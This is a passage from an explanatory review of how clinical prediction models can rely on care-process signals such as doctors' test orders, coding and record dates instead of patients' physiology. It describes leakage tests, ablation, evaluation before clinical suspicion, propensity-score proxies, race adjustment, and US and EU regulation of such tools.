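Developers can automate this filter and test it. *OncoTraj* (2026) describes a public benchmark for predicting when lung cancers stop responding to a drug. Its developers found that two inputs used tumour samples taken after the prediction date. They added a test that builds the inputs with the date filter, builds them again after deleting every later row, and checks that the results are identical. Excluding the later data cut the model's score from 0.92 to chance. Nearly every patient's cancer eventually progressed, so the outcome barely varied, and the low score didn't prove that the remaining inputs were useless. The developers also had to redefine the outcome.

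Such a test relies on the recorded dates, so a discharge code stored under the admission date would pass. Ramadan and colleagues note that the MIMIC databases have no log of changes to diagnosis codes, so nobody can reconstruct what a doctor would have seen on a given day. Summaries also need checking. The developers of the event-graph model found the total length of stay it had used in a summary of the visit, during an audit separate from their check of input times. Even a patient number can reveal the outcome. As *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* explains, a low number may mean a sick patient if a hospital collects sick and healthy patients from separate sources and numbers them in sequence.

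Correct dates also don't rule out a proxy. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) discusses models that read clinical notes to predict when patients will go home. Developers usually filter the notes by date and delete explicit discharge terms, but these steps don't systematically catch indirect signs of a decision staff have already made.

### Train a model on the care process alone

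A developer can test how well care-process variables predict the outcome on their own, as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues did with hospital charges. If the full model is barely more accurate than this benchmark, its clinical measurements add little to the prediction.

Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, tested for such a dependence using public intensive care records. The task was to predict sepsis within 12 hours. A model given only how long the patient had been in intensive care and how often staff had taken each measurement in the past six hours had an AUROC of 0.761. Adding the clinical values raised the AUROC to 0.779.

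The gain of 0.018 can understate how much information clinical values contain, because some of that information is already reflected in the attention a patient gets. The benchmark also includes the hour of the stay, which isn't a clinician's decision. The gain also depends on how a developer prepares the values. Most are blank in any given hour, and on the same task, filling each blank with the patient's last result raised AUROC by 0.046. If a developer handles the values badly, the benchmark will look stronger than it is.

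The test data must come from patients who are not in the training data. When Hendel split each patient's hours between the two sets, filling the blanks seemed to add 0.163 instead of 0.046. The model could identify patients from the training data, partly by how staff monitored them. A classifier given only the measurement counts from two records could tell whether they came from the same patient with an AUROC of 0.879, compared with 0.850 using the clinical values. The AUROC for counts fell to 0.685 when Hendel compared each patient with similar ones, so some of this signal reflects the type of patient.

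### Keep the pattern of measurement and remove the values

*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) used a narrower control. The study drew on 2.8 million laboratory results from the electronic records of 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer at a Munich hospital. Its model used 10 to 30 days of results from 39 routine tests to predict which of 162 diagnoses would newly appear in the record within two years.

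| Model | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.734 |
| Number of measurements and length of the period only | 0.649 |
| Full model with the tests' identities shuffled | 0.57 |

Lübberstedt and colleagues conclude that the full model relies on which test gave which value, not on how often doctors ordered tests. The shuffling supports this. It put, for example, sodium values where the model expected creatinine, and most of the accuracy disappeared even though the overall amount of testing was unchanged.

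The 0.649 is still well above chance, so the amount of testing predicts complications fairly well without any test results. Some of that score may come from age and sex, which the researchers gave to their models built on a single type of summary. The score also shows what a model could learn from testing patterns, which may differ from what the full model learned. The researchers deliberately removed much of the pattern from the full model's inputs. They used only routine tests, averaged repeat results from the same day and filled in every missing value, so the inputs did not show which tests a doctor had ordered on a given day. The inputs still showed how many days had measurements and how far apart those days were.

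Shuffling is also limited because it gives a trained model inputs unlike its training data, so accuracy would probably fall even if a retrained model could do well from the pattern alone. The shuffled and counts-only results are more informative together than separately.

### Remove variables and retrain

Another test is to remove a suspicious input, retrain the model and see how much accuracy it loses. A large loss is a warning that the model depends on that input, but a small loss is harder to interpret because another input may carry the same information.

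Removing care-process variables one at a time can fail to reveal a model's dependence on them. Suppose doctors suspect an infection in 100 of 1,000 patients and order a blood culture, a lactate test and antibiotics for all 100. Of these patients, 40 have an infection, compared with 10 of the other 900. A model that uses only the three orders depends entirely on doctors' suspicions and has an AUROC of 0.87. If the developer removes any one or two of the orders, the AUROC stays at 0.87 because the remaining orders identify the same patients. It falls to 0.5 only when the developer removes all three.

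The Munich study contains a real example, with age in place of an order. Lübberstedt and colleagues first blanked out one input at a time in the finished model, and blanking out age worsened predictions of death and cardiovascular disease the most. But when they retrained the model without age, its median AUROC changed by only 0.004. One likely reason is that the records included eGFR, an estimate of kidney function that laboratories calculate partly from age, so the retrained model could recover much of the missing information. In an American registry that lacked eGFR, leaving out age lowered the AUROC by 0.024.

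Developers can blank out an input to test whether a finished model uses it, or retrain without the input to test whether a new model needs it. To test whether a model depends on clinicians' suspicion, they should remove whole groups of related inputs, such as every order, drug and consultation that an infection might prompt. Even then, extra vital-sign readings or the spacing of measurements may carry some of the same signal.

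*Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) tested three such methods in models that predicted central-line-associated bloodstream infections. All three performed similarly whether or not the model had variables that marked missing values. This null result is ambiguous, because whether a value was missing may have carried little information, or other inputs may already have contained that information.

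### Score only the predictions made before suspicion

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and evaluate only the predictions it made before the record showed signs that clinicians had recognized the condition, as researchers did with Epic's sepsis models. This test best matches the intended use when a hospital wants warnings about cases its doctors haven't yet recognized.

The result depends on which marker of clinical suspicion is used, and Yang and colleagues compare four kinds. A written note of concern may come earliest, but doctors write such notes inconsistently. A diagnostic order has a clear time but may be part of routine screening. Treatment usually comes later, and a code can lag by days. The researchers recommend choosing the marker in advance, repeating the analysis with plausible alternatives and stating what happens to patients who have no marker. No choice removes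 all traces of suspicion, because a worried nurse may measure a patient more often before anyone places an order. The cut-off is also crude in billing data, where a developer may be able to separate events only by day.

An early cut-off also changes which patients and predictions are in the test. Suppose a model uses only vital signs. Of 100 patients with sepsis, 60 arrive obviously ill, and doctors order cultures for them before the model produces its first score. The other 40 look fairly well at first. The model ranks an obviously ill patient above a random patient without sepsis 95% of the time, but does so for the others only 65% of the time. Its overall AUROC is

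(60 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.65) / 100 = 0.83

A test limited to scores from before the first order includes only the 40 harder cases. With the same comparison patients, the AUROC therefore falls by 0.18 to 0.65, even though the model never used an order.

This is why Yang and colleagues object to interpreting the drop as the clinicians' contribution. They advise comparing similar patients over similar periods where possible. Whatever caused the drop, 0.65 is the right figure here for a hospital that wants early warnings.

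Where records contain no good marker, a developer can leave a gap between the inputs and the outcome, as with the exclusion windows for pancreatic cancer. When Lübberstedt and colleagues excluded outcomes from the first 90 days, the AUROC stayed at 0.70 for death but fell by 0.06 for bacterial infections. Excluding early outcomes also changes the mix of patients. Of the excluded kidney disease cases, 42% had another qualifying event later, so the exclusion removed many patients with recurring disease along with the work-up.

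### Test where practice differs

As the home-visit example showed, external validation can reveal a dependence on local care only if practice differs at the new site. Yang and colleagues construct an example with two groups of doctors. Half of each group's patients have a condition, and each group orders a test for the half it suspects of having it. These suspicions are correct for 90% of the patients the first group tests and 60% of those the second group tests. A model trained on an equal mix of both groups' patients predicts a 75% risk for every patient with a test order.

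| | More reliable doctors | Less reliable doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an order | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted risk after an order | 75% | 75% |
| Actual risk after an order | 90% | 60% |
| Patients the model classifies correctly | 90% | 60% |

The model is least useful for the second group, where doctors most need help. Its average squared error for that group is 0.2625, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% for everyone. A hospital that monitored only how often doctors ordered the test would see no difference between the groups.

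Real comparisons are harder to interpret. Lübberstedt and colleagues applied their model, without retraining it, to patients with the same cancers at a Boston hospital (in MIMIC-IV) and to patients in a US myeloma registry.

| AUROC | Munich | Boston hospital | US registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Type 2 diabetes | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Bacterial infections | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
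| Fungal infections | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The researchers link the uneven losses to coding. Germany and the United States differ in whether hospitals must code the organism behind an infection and in which extra diagnoses hospitals are paid for coding. But the patients also differed, since the Boston patients were acutely ill inpatients and the registry followed people with newly diagnosed myeloma. The researchers accept that they can't separate differences in recording from differences in patients using the codes alone.

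Before choosing a site, a developer should find out how its ordering rules, staffing and coding differ from those behind the training data.

### Yang's framework

Yang and colleagues organise these checks around what a model's owner claims it can do. They distinguish four sources of concern.

| Source of concern | Example | Leakage? | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later information enters an earlier prediction | A discharge code | Yes | Freeze the record as staff saw it at the time |
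| Clinicians' judgement enters the inputs | An unplanned lactate test | No | Trace the input's origin and test before several recognition markers |
| Clinicians' judgement helps define the outcome | First antibiotic as the start of an illness | No | State how staff confirm and date the outcome |
| Treatment changes the outcome | Death after early antibiotics | No | Say that predictions assume usual care, and study treatment effects separately |

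They argue that before a hospital uses a model, it should know whether the information behind the model's accuracy exists when staff most need help, and whether anyone has validated the model under the conditions that will apply when that information changes.

Leakage checks can't resolve either question because they only establish that an input was available when the model ran, and an order prompted by a doctor's suspicion meets that condition. Ordinary external validation also falls short, because doctors at the second hospital may supply the same clues, and the overall score combines predictions made before and after they did. Yang and colleagues still require validation at the hospital that will use the model, and it must cover the intended stage of care. They object to treating a good overall score at another site as sufficient.

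They also prove that a model can predict an outcome perfectly and hours ahead, yet send alerts only after the doctor first suspects it. In the hypothetical sepsis case, for example, the alert followed the antibiotics. This can happen without leakage, even when the outcome's definition doesn't depend on the doctor's opinion.

Some developers claim that their model does more than forecast and recognises a change in the patient before clinicians do. For this claim, Yang and colleagues require an independent judgement of when the change became recognisable. In their example, reviewers assess patients on the third day after pancreatic surgery using only what was in the record by 6 am, without knowing the model's output or who later developed a complication. The developer then checks whether the model agrees with the reviewers and whether its alerts come after the change became recognisable but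 before the recognition marker. An alert that comes before the change became recognisable may be a valid forecast, but it isn't evidence that the model recognised a change that had already happened.

Yang and colleagues propose this framework without analysing any datasets, and they leave the cost and reliability of the reviews to be worked out for each use. Their reference isn't fully free of clinicians' influence, since reviewers may rely on measurements that someone took because they were worried about the patient. The mathematical examples prove that a model can score well without adding anything to doctors' judgement, but they don't show how often this happens.

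### Score the dataset before training

A developer can also search a dataset for likely shortcuts before building the model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, G-AUDIT, that gives each attribute in the data two scores. An attribute can be anything recorded about a patient or about how staff collected the data, such as age, clinic or a missing test.

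*Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute)

H measures uncertainty, so utility is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the label, adjusted for chance. *Detectability* measures how well a separate model can predict the attribute from the data. Both matter because a model can exploit a link between the hospital and the label only if it can infer the hospital from the inputs.

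One test used 5,201 passages from medical notes at Johns Hopkins, and the task was to identify language that stigmatises patients. For two of the three kinds of language, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex, so a model would be more likely to learn the specialty. Such a model could still be unfair, because about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black and all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women.

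Another test used death as the label in 34,386 intensive care records from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-IV. Missing values were among the most detectable attributes, along with the use of a ventilator and of drugs that raise blood pressure. To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial attribute to the data, trained models, and then reversed the attribute's link with death in the test set. When that link was as strong as that of some real attributes, AUROC fell by as much as 0.2. This is a worst case, because an attribute's link with death would rarely reverse when a model is moved to another hospital.

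A high score doesn't prove that an attribute is a shortcut. For example, a ventilator reflects a doctor's decision, but also a patient's inability to breathe unaided. Drenkow and colleagues say that experts still have to decide which attributes are legitimate predictors. The method also can't score unrecorded attributes, including the suspicion that prompted an order.

Choosing the inputs by hand doesn't remove the risk. In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tried to identify past cases of acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure, among 1,953 patients in MIMIC-IV. Their model estimated clinical concepts that a doctor would recognise, such as organ failure scores, and used them to make the diagnosis. They report that even these curated variables can act as shortcuts if they are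 proxies for the label. For example, a low ratio of oxygen in the blood to oxygen in the air supplied is part of how doctors define ARDS.

The researchers then used a language model to extract more facts from the notes, such as pneumonia or heart failure. In a separate group of 50 patients, sensitivity rose from 57% to 95%, or from about 12 to 20 of the 21 cases. The information shared between predictions and labels almost tripled, which the researchers took as a sign that the model relied less on shortcuts.

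The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. The shared information rises whenever predictions improve, whatever the reason. The clinician who assigned the labels had read notes, X-ray reports and heart scans, and the language model processed the same kinds of document. The researchers also asked it whether the discharge summary suggested ARDS, so some of the new inputs may restate the label. The study gives good reason to suspect familiar clinical variables, but it doesn't establish how much the first model relied on them as shortcuts.

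### Why a feature-importance chart can't settle the question

A feature-importance chart ranks inputs by how much they affect a model's predictions. It can point to an input that needs investigation, such as the blood-pressure drugs in the hypertension model. But a chart drawn from the original records can't show whether a predictor is spurious, because that depends on the conditions in which the model will be used.

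The chart also can't show why an input predicts the outcome. Yang and colleagues describe two situations that produce identical data. In one, doctors order a test because they correctly suspect a disease. In the other, the patient's condition triggers the same order through a routine process, regardless of what doctors suspect. The same model would fit both sets of records and give the same chart, although its predictions would rely on doctors' judgement only in the first situation. Telling the two apart requires finding out why staff placed the orders.

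Correlated inputs make the importance ranking unstable. In the example of three orders for suspected infection, one chart might show all the importance on the culture order, while another might split it among the three so that each looks minor.

A chart of the variables that matter most to a model can look medically sensible even if the model depends on the care process. In the Munich study, glucose mattered most for predicting type 2 diabetes and eGFR for kidney disease, which Lübberstedt and colleagues consider consistent with known biology. But doctors diagnose both diseases from these tests, so the model may partly predict when a doctor will record what the results already show. The researchers acknowledge that some codes may record a condition that was already present but undocumented.

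### What the guidelines require

Two international guidelines cover parts of this problem. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a clinical prediction model. One item is any difference between the development and evaluation data in health care setting, eligibility criteria, outcome and predictors. Readers need these details to judge whether data from a second hospital really tested the model. The guideline also says that evaluation data should represent the people on whom the model will be used.

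TRIPOD+AI covers reporting, so researchers can follow it fully and still describe a model that only reproduces doctors' suspicions. The scoring system in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) has the same limitation because it measures how completely a study reports its methods.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the studies themselves. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering participants and data sources, predictors, outcome and analysis. Assessors check whether predictors are available at the time of intended use, how and when researchers measured the outcome, and whether leakage is a risk, according to *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that applied the tool. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic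 models for predicting type 2 diabetes* reports that an answer of "no" or "probably no" counts against the study.

The PROBAST+AI glossary defines leakage narrowly, as development data entering the evaluation. A discharge code used to predict death in the same stay doesn't meet that definition, though it should fail the tool's check that predictors are available when the model is used. An order prompted by a doctor's suspicion can pass both checks, because it is visible when the model runs. Assessors also rate whether a model's participants, predictors and outcome suit their own intended use. An assessor who wants warnings before doctors suspect anything could mark the model down there, but only if she knows that the order reflects a doctor's suspicion.

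## Should these predictors be removed, and what works instead?

Whether a developer should remove care-process variables depends on what the model is for. Planners forecast the use of care, so past use belongs in their models. Drug-safety researchers collect hundreds of such variables to make fairer comparisons between treatments. Developers should be more cautious with models that guide the care of individual patients, but even there, removing variables is often not the best remedy.

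### Forecasting for a whole province

Two of the Ontario models show how administrative data can help with planning. Ravaut, Harish and colleagues (2021), in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model Using Administrative Health Data*, predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes. Ravaut, Sadeghi and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting adverse outcomes due to diabetes complications with machine learning*, predicted which people with diabetes would need hospital or outpatient care for a complication. The inputs came from claims, hospital stays, prescriptions, census data and some laboratory results. Both teams tested their models on new patients in a later year.

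| | New type 2 diabetes | Diabetes complications |
|---|---|---|
| People in the study | 2.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Number of inputs | Over 300 | About 700 |
| Time between inputs and outcome | 5 years | 3 years |
| AUROC | 0.803 | 0.777 on average |
| Share of costs among those at highest predicted risk | 26% in the top 5% | 11% in the top 1% |

The complications average covers five outcomes, from amputation (0.689) to dangerously high or low blood sugar (0.844). A random 1% of patients would account for about 1% of the costs, so the ranking is useful for setting a budget.

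Harish and colleagues report that all four Ontario models were well calibrated overall and in groups such as rural residents and people in deprived areas. However, both diabetes models overestimated risk for the people they ranked highest, and the model of new diabetes slightly overestimated it for people with many recorded contacts with care. These errors matter less for a planner who adds up risks across a region than for a clinic that starts with the highest-ranked people.

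Good calibration here means that predictions agree with recorded care. Immigrants made up a smaller share of the top 1% for complications than of all patients. Ravaut and colleagues cite earlier studies in which immigrants had a lower risk, but the label counted only complications that led to care, so a group that sought less care would also appear to have a lower risk. Which explanation is correct doesn't matter for a hospital budget, but it does for deciding which communities need help, a use the researchers also propose.

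The model of new diabetes also left out about 192,000 people whose last recorded contact with care came too early. A planner making a real forecast couldn't apply this exclusion, because it depends on who will use care in the future.

Harish and colleagues draw three lessons from the four models. The training data should suit the intended use. The team should follow established methods and report them openly. It should also include people who know where the data came from, as well as people who can build models and judge their effects. The first lesson is the most relevant to proxies and is easy to violate. Both diabetes papers state that their models are not for individual care, yet the complications paper suggests using its model to identify individuals who would benefit from closer follow-up. All the evidence is retrospective, and both papers call for further validation before anyone uses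 the models.

### Using hundreds of proxies on purpose

Suppose researchers want to know whether drug A causes more deaths than drug B. Doctors may give drug A to frailer patients, and a claims file has no measure of frailty. Researchers usually adjust for such differences with a *propensity score*, the probability that a patient would receive drug A given her recorded characteristics. They compare patients with similar scores, but this balances only the characteristics included in the score, so the groups may still differ in frailty.

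The high-dimensional propensity score adds stand-ins for confounders missing from the data. As *How Effective Are Machine Learning and Doubly Robust Estimators* explains, researchers first choose the confounders they know about, which always stay in the score. Software then searches the diagnoses, procedures and drugs recorded before treatment began, and ranks the codes by how much each could distort the treatment comparison. The researchers add the highest-ranked codes, often several hundred, to the score.

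According to *Is there a competitive advantage to using multivariate statistical or machine learning*, the ranking uses the Bross formula:

distortion = (p₁ × (r − 1) + 1) / (p₀ × (r − 1) + 1)

Here p₁ is the share of drug A patients with the code, p₀ is the share of drug B patients with it, and r is the death rate of people with the code divided by that of people without it. Suppose 20% of drug A patients and 5% of drug B patients have a claim for a walking frame, and people with such a claim die at three times the rate of people without one. The distortion is (0.20 × 2 + 1) / (0.05 × 2 + 1), or 1.27, so drug A would seem to raise the death rate by 27% even if it had no effect. A code equally common in both groups would have a distortion of 1 and rank near the bottom.

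The researchers use a claim for a walking frame only to compare people who are about equally frail, so it doesn't matter that the frame itself doesn't cause death. They also select the codes separately in each database, so a code doesn't have to mean the same thing in another hospital or another year. A developer who trains a prediction model in one place and sells it in another relies on the codes meaning the same thing in both.

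The method can still fail in several ways:

- **No code reflects the confounder.** *Machine learning for improving high‐dimensional proxy confounder adjustment in healthcare database studies* notes that expert-chosen variables may be inadequate because some confounders are unknown or unmeasured. Extra codes help only if they carry information about those confounders. *Propensity Score Methods in Health Technology Assessment* warns that any propensity score is only as good as the recorded data.
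- **A code reflects only the choice of drug.** If one clinic habitually prescribes drug A, a code peculiar to that clinic will predict treatment but not death. Adjusting for it can increase the distortion from confounders that remain unmeasured. The Bross formula should rank such a code low, but when deaths are few, chance may push it up the list.
- **A code records an effect of treatment.** If drug A causes falls, adjusting for later claims for fractures would hide some of its harm. Researchers therefore need correct dates, just as they do to prevent leakage.

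A propensity score that predicts treatment almost perfectly is also a bad sign, because it means hardly any patients on drug A have a similar patient on drug B to be compared with.

In *Performance of the high-dimensional propensity score in adjusting for unmeasured confounders*, Guertin, Rahme and LeLorier (2016) tested how well the method handles hidden confounders by building one score from six types of data and another from only two of them. Such a test can show whether the codes in two types of data stand in for information in the other four, but not whether they stand in for something missing from all six.

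### Removing the variables

For a model that guides individual care, the simplest remedy is to remove the suspicious inputs and retrain. The loss of accuracy varied in the retrospective comparisons described earlier. AUROC fell by 0.12 without mechanical ventilation in the Mexican Covid-19 model, but only by about 0.03 without drugs in the pancreatic cancer model and 0.02 without test orders in the South Korean ward model. Ventilation leaked information about the outcome, so a developer would have to remove it whatever the loss. The smaller losses don't prove that the models stopped depending on the care process, since other inputs may carry the same information.

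Removal also leaves other causes of error in place. The pneumonia models learned that asthma was protective because of the treatment asthma patients later received, so removing past treatments from the inputs would not have helped. The care-management tool that used cost as its label had no race input and still underestimated Black patients' needs, so the developers had to change the label to correct the error.

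There is little evidence from models in use. Epic's second sepsis model addressed the concern about antibiotics as inputs and was more accurate than the first, but Epic changed so much else at the same time that nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the inputs.

### Modelling how illness gets recorded

A developer can keep the care-process variables and model how they affect the records. In the earlier example of two equally ill groups, doctors detected 80% of cases in one group and 40% in the other, so the recorded rates were 8% and 4%. A developer who knew the detection rates could divide each recorded rate by the matching detection rate and recover the true rate of 10% in both groups.

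The records don't show what share of true cases was detected. A recorded rate of 4% could reflect a true rate of 10% with 40% detection or a true rate of 8% with 50% detection. Any correction therefore requires outside information or an assumption to distinguish between such explanations. The method for chronic kidney disease, for example, relies on the assumption that late disease prompts testing at the same rate in everyone.

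The evidence for that method comes mainly from simulations. The best retrospective evidence for such corrections comes from the diabetes model that accounted for lack of insurance, because its developers could check it against people's true disease status.

CONCERN, the warning system based on nurses' behaviour, was tested in a randomised trial. But it uses the pattern of recording as a signal instead of correcting for it, so the trial isn't evidence that these corrections work.

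### Predicting risk without treatment

The pneumonia project showed that a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient needs the risk under a stated policy, such as "send this patient home" or "start the drug today", rather than under usual care. The records show each patient's outcome under only one policy, so the developer has to estimate outcomes under the others from similar patients.

One method gives extra weight to patients whose treatment was unusual. Suppose a hospital admitted 900 of its 1,000 pneumonia patients and sent the other 100 home, and wants to know how many would have died if it had sent everyone home.

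| | Mild cases | Severe cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Sent home | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Deaths among those sent home | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Patients each one represents | 5 | 30 | |
| Estimated deaths if all went home | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The simple death rate among people sent home is 10%, but most of them were mild cases. After weighting, the estimate for all 1,000 patients is 20%. This answer is right only under three assumptions:

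- The records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. If severity were missing, as it often is from claims, the estimate would stay at 10%.
- Patients of every kind had some chance of going home. If doctors had admitted every severe case, the data would contain nothing about how such patients fare at home.
- The policy has one clear meaning. "Sent home" may cover both patients who had a nurse visiting daily and patients who had no help at all.

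Even when all three hold, the estimate can be fragile. Here it depends mostly on 20 severe cases, and two more deaths among them would raise it from 20% to 26%.

Mathematical proofs and simulations can show that the weighting works under these assumptions, but developers can't use claims data to verify that the assumptions are true. A stronger check uses a randomised trial, which assigns some patients to go without treatment at random. The developer predicts the untreated risk of patients in the trial's control group and compares the predictions with their actual outcomes. This requires a control group that resembles the patients the hospital will treat, and for many established treatments no recent trial has one.

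### Training for stability across sites

If a predictor works in one hospital but not in another, a developer can train on both and penalise the model for relying on it. A simple version of this method minimises

average error across hospitals + λ × variation in error between hospitals

where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for consistency. In the home-visit example, a visit meant frailty in one region and merely being over 75 in another. A model trained for stability on both regions should give the visit less weight.

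The method can only detect differences that exist among the training sites. If every hospital spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the link between low cost and apparent good health will look stable across sites.

Retrospective results have been disappointing. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested these methods across different periods at one Boston hospital, where they did not produce more robust models than ordinary training on the same years. Experts at the same hospital had more success merging renamed items into clinical concepts, but that solved only the narrower problem of changing item names.

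Hospitals can also accept that practice differs and retrain the model locally. Retraining recovered part of the accuracy that the Danish pancreatic cancer model lost among US veterans. Four health systems also retrained Epic's second sepsis model before using it. Local retraining fits a model more closely to local habits, so it can restore accuracy without removing the model's dependence on care-process variables.

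### Race as a correction for poor data

Some inputs are less reliable for one group than for another. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied this problem in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, using the example of family history of colorectal cancer, which patients often report from memory. Their data came from surveys and cancer registries, not claims, and covered 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, most of them recruited through community health centres.

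| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a family history | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Didn't know | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Developed colorectal cancer within 10 years | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Odds of cancer with a reported family history, relative to those without | 0.98 | 1.74 |

A reported family history predicted cancer in white participants but not in Black participants. A model without race had to give family history the same weight for everyone, an odds ratio of 1.26, which was too low for white participants and too high for Black participants. A second model included race and let the weight of family history differ by race.

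Adding race hardly changed AUROC, which rose from 0.606 to 0.613. Calibration improved more noticeably, because the model without race had underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. Adding race also raised the share of Black participants in the half of the sample at highest predicted risk, from 66.1% to 74.4%. If a clinic used predicted risk to decide whom to offer screening, removing race would mean fewer offers to Black patients.

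A simple calculation suggests that underreported family history explains only a small part of the pattern, although Zink and colleagues conclude that it is an important cause. Suppose that 10% of Black participants had a family history, that only 5.9% reported it, and that it raised risk as much as in white participants. The group reporting no history would then include a few people who had one, raising the group's average risk by about 3%. The measured ratio would fall from 1.74 to about 1.69, still far above 0.98. Something else must account for most of the gap, perhaps mistaken reports or other differences in risk.

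The change in who ranked highest probably has little to do with family history either. About 94% of Black participants reported none, and for them the second model only raised the baseline risk, giving them odds 1.38 times those of comparable white participants. The study is good retrospective evidence that race improved this model's calibration, but weaker evidence that it did so by correcting poor data.

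There are serious reasons to remove race from clinical tools. Zink and colleagues acknowledge that some adjustments rest on dubious data or racist beliefs, and that people have mistaken the effects of social conditions for biological differences. An adjustment can also put Black patients in a lower risk category, which can keep them from getting care. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools.

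Whether adding race helps depends largely on whether the error is in an input or in the outcome. If the outcome is recorded correctly but an input is less reliable for one group, adding race can let the model rely on that input less. If the outcome itself is wrong, race can help the model learn the error, as may have happened in the recurrence models of Khor and colleagues. Zink and colleagues list a biased label among the cases where adjusting for race may not help.

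Developers should check the label against an independent measure of illness before using race as an input. Better family histories would also reduce the need for a correction. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) offers health systems criteria for deciding when to keep race.

### Who has to check?

In the United States, one of the main federal duties is about to end. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), developers of certified software that offers a predictive tool have had to manage the tool's risks since January 2025 and give users 31 pieces of information about it, including its intended use, training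 data, validation and known risks.

ONC proposed removing this "model card" in full in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, its draft of a wider deregulation. The final rule removes it, as *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) also reports. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the general effective date at 60 days after the rule's publication on 28 October. Nonalgorithmic gives 28 December as the end date for both the model card and the risk-management duty, so they still apply in early December 2026.

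According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC justified the removal by arguing that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who buy and oversee such tools. A card's description of the training data gave those staff a starting point for questions, although it would not have shown that a lactate order reflects a doctor's suspicion. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, if they have the bargaining power and know what to ask for.

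The non-discrimination rule, issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, applies to health programmes that receive federal money. Its § 92.210 prohibits discrimination through patient care decision support tools, a category much broader than diagnostic software. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists risk assessment, eligibility and utilisation management tools among those covered. The section also requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each.

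By that wording, the duty to identify tools depends on their inputs. The duty would cover a model like the one Zink and colleagues favour, because it uses race. It would also have covered the cost-based care-management tool, which did not use race but did use age and sex. However, a hospital that checked only how the tool used age and sex could miss the racial bias in its label. The general prohibition would still apply, but someone would have to discover the bias first.

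In October 2025, a federal court struck down provisions of the rule to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity, according to the *Notice of Vacatur Regarding Certain Provisions* (2026) from the US health department (HHS). The notice does not list Section 92.210 among those provisions, and the rest of the rule remains in force. HHS said in a press release on the decision that it would continue to enforce the protections covering race, colour, national origin, age and disability, as well as the remaining protections against sex discrimination.

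The European Union has adopted stricter duties, but they do not apply yet. As adopted in 2024, its AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for possible biases. The high-risk uses it lists include deciding who is eligible for public health services, setting prices for health insurance and triaging emergency patients. Later amendments, which the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes as simplification, postponed the high-risk rules. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. They were delayed partly because the technical standards that developers would follow were not ready. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.
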